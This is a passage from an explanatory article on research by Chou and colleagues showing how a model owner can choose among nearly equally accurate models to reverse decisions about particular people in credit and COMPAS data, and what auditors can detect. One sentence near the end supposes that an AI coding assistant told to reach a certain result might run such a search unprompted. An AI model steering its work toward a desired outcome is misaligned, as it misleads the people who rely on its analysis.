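| Dataset | People tested | Reversible, Brier score only | Reversible, several measures |
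|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 1,899 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Florida defendants (COMPAS data) | 563 | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Incomes of American adults | 9,761 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German credit | 200 | 48.5% | 35.0% |

The stricter test added checks on ranking, on calibration and, where the data allowed, on differences between groups. It reduced the owner's freedom but did not remove it. The German figure is probably due largely to the small dataset, since a 1% difference in error among 200 people could easily arise by chance. In such a case, an honest modeller's choice would be nearly as arbitrary as a dishonest one's. A soft search also changes decisions about people other than the target, so it is less precise than an edit.

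The researchers also tried Reconcile, an algorithm that uses observed outcomes to settle disagreements between two models. On the defendants' data, both models ended with the manipulator's preferred decision in 31% of cases, compared with 7.5% when the second model was a random near-equal model. Part of the gap arises because a random model often agreed with the reference model from the start.

Input robustness gives no protection against a lender's choice between versions of a model. On the invented scorecard, lowering the weight on credit use from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the refused applicant's score from −0.20 to 0.04 and gets her approved. Both versions are monotonic, and the decision from each can be certified against small changes to her file. The certificates are correct, but they don't show why the lender chose one version over the other.

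The kinds of manipulation an auditor can detect depend on the auditor's access. An auditor who can only submit test cases can't detect either kind. With the training data and code, the auditor can detect an edited model, because retraining produces the original instead, but can't detect a softly manipulated model, because retraining reproduces it exactly. Detecting soft manipulation requires the owner to have filed a plan in advance for choosing the model, a practice known as pre-registration. Chou and colleagues found no pre-registration requirement in any of the legal settings they surveyed, and American credit rules guarantee only documentation.

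Chou and colleagues have no evidence that lenders or courts do this, and they tested on public datasets rather than working systems. The motive is clearest in a dispute, where a lender might defend an old refusal with a model it built afterwards. They recommend that firms keep dated versions of their models, so that a court judges a contested decision by the model that made it. They add that an AI coding assistant told to reach a certain result might run the same search without anyone intending to cheat.

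Pre-registration suits a single analysis for a trial better than a credit model that the lender updates every few months. Keeping dated versions of such a model prevents the lender from switching versions after a decision, but not from making a biased choice beforehand. A published formula such as the Public Safety Assessment is harder to adjust for or against one person, because any change to its points table would be public and would apply to every later defendant.
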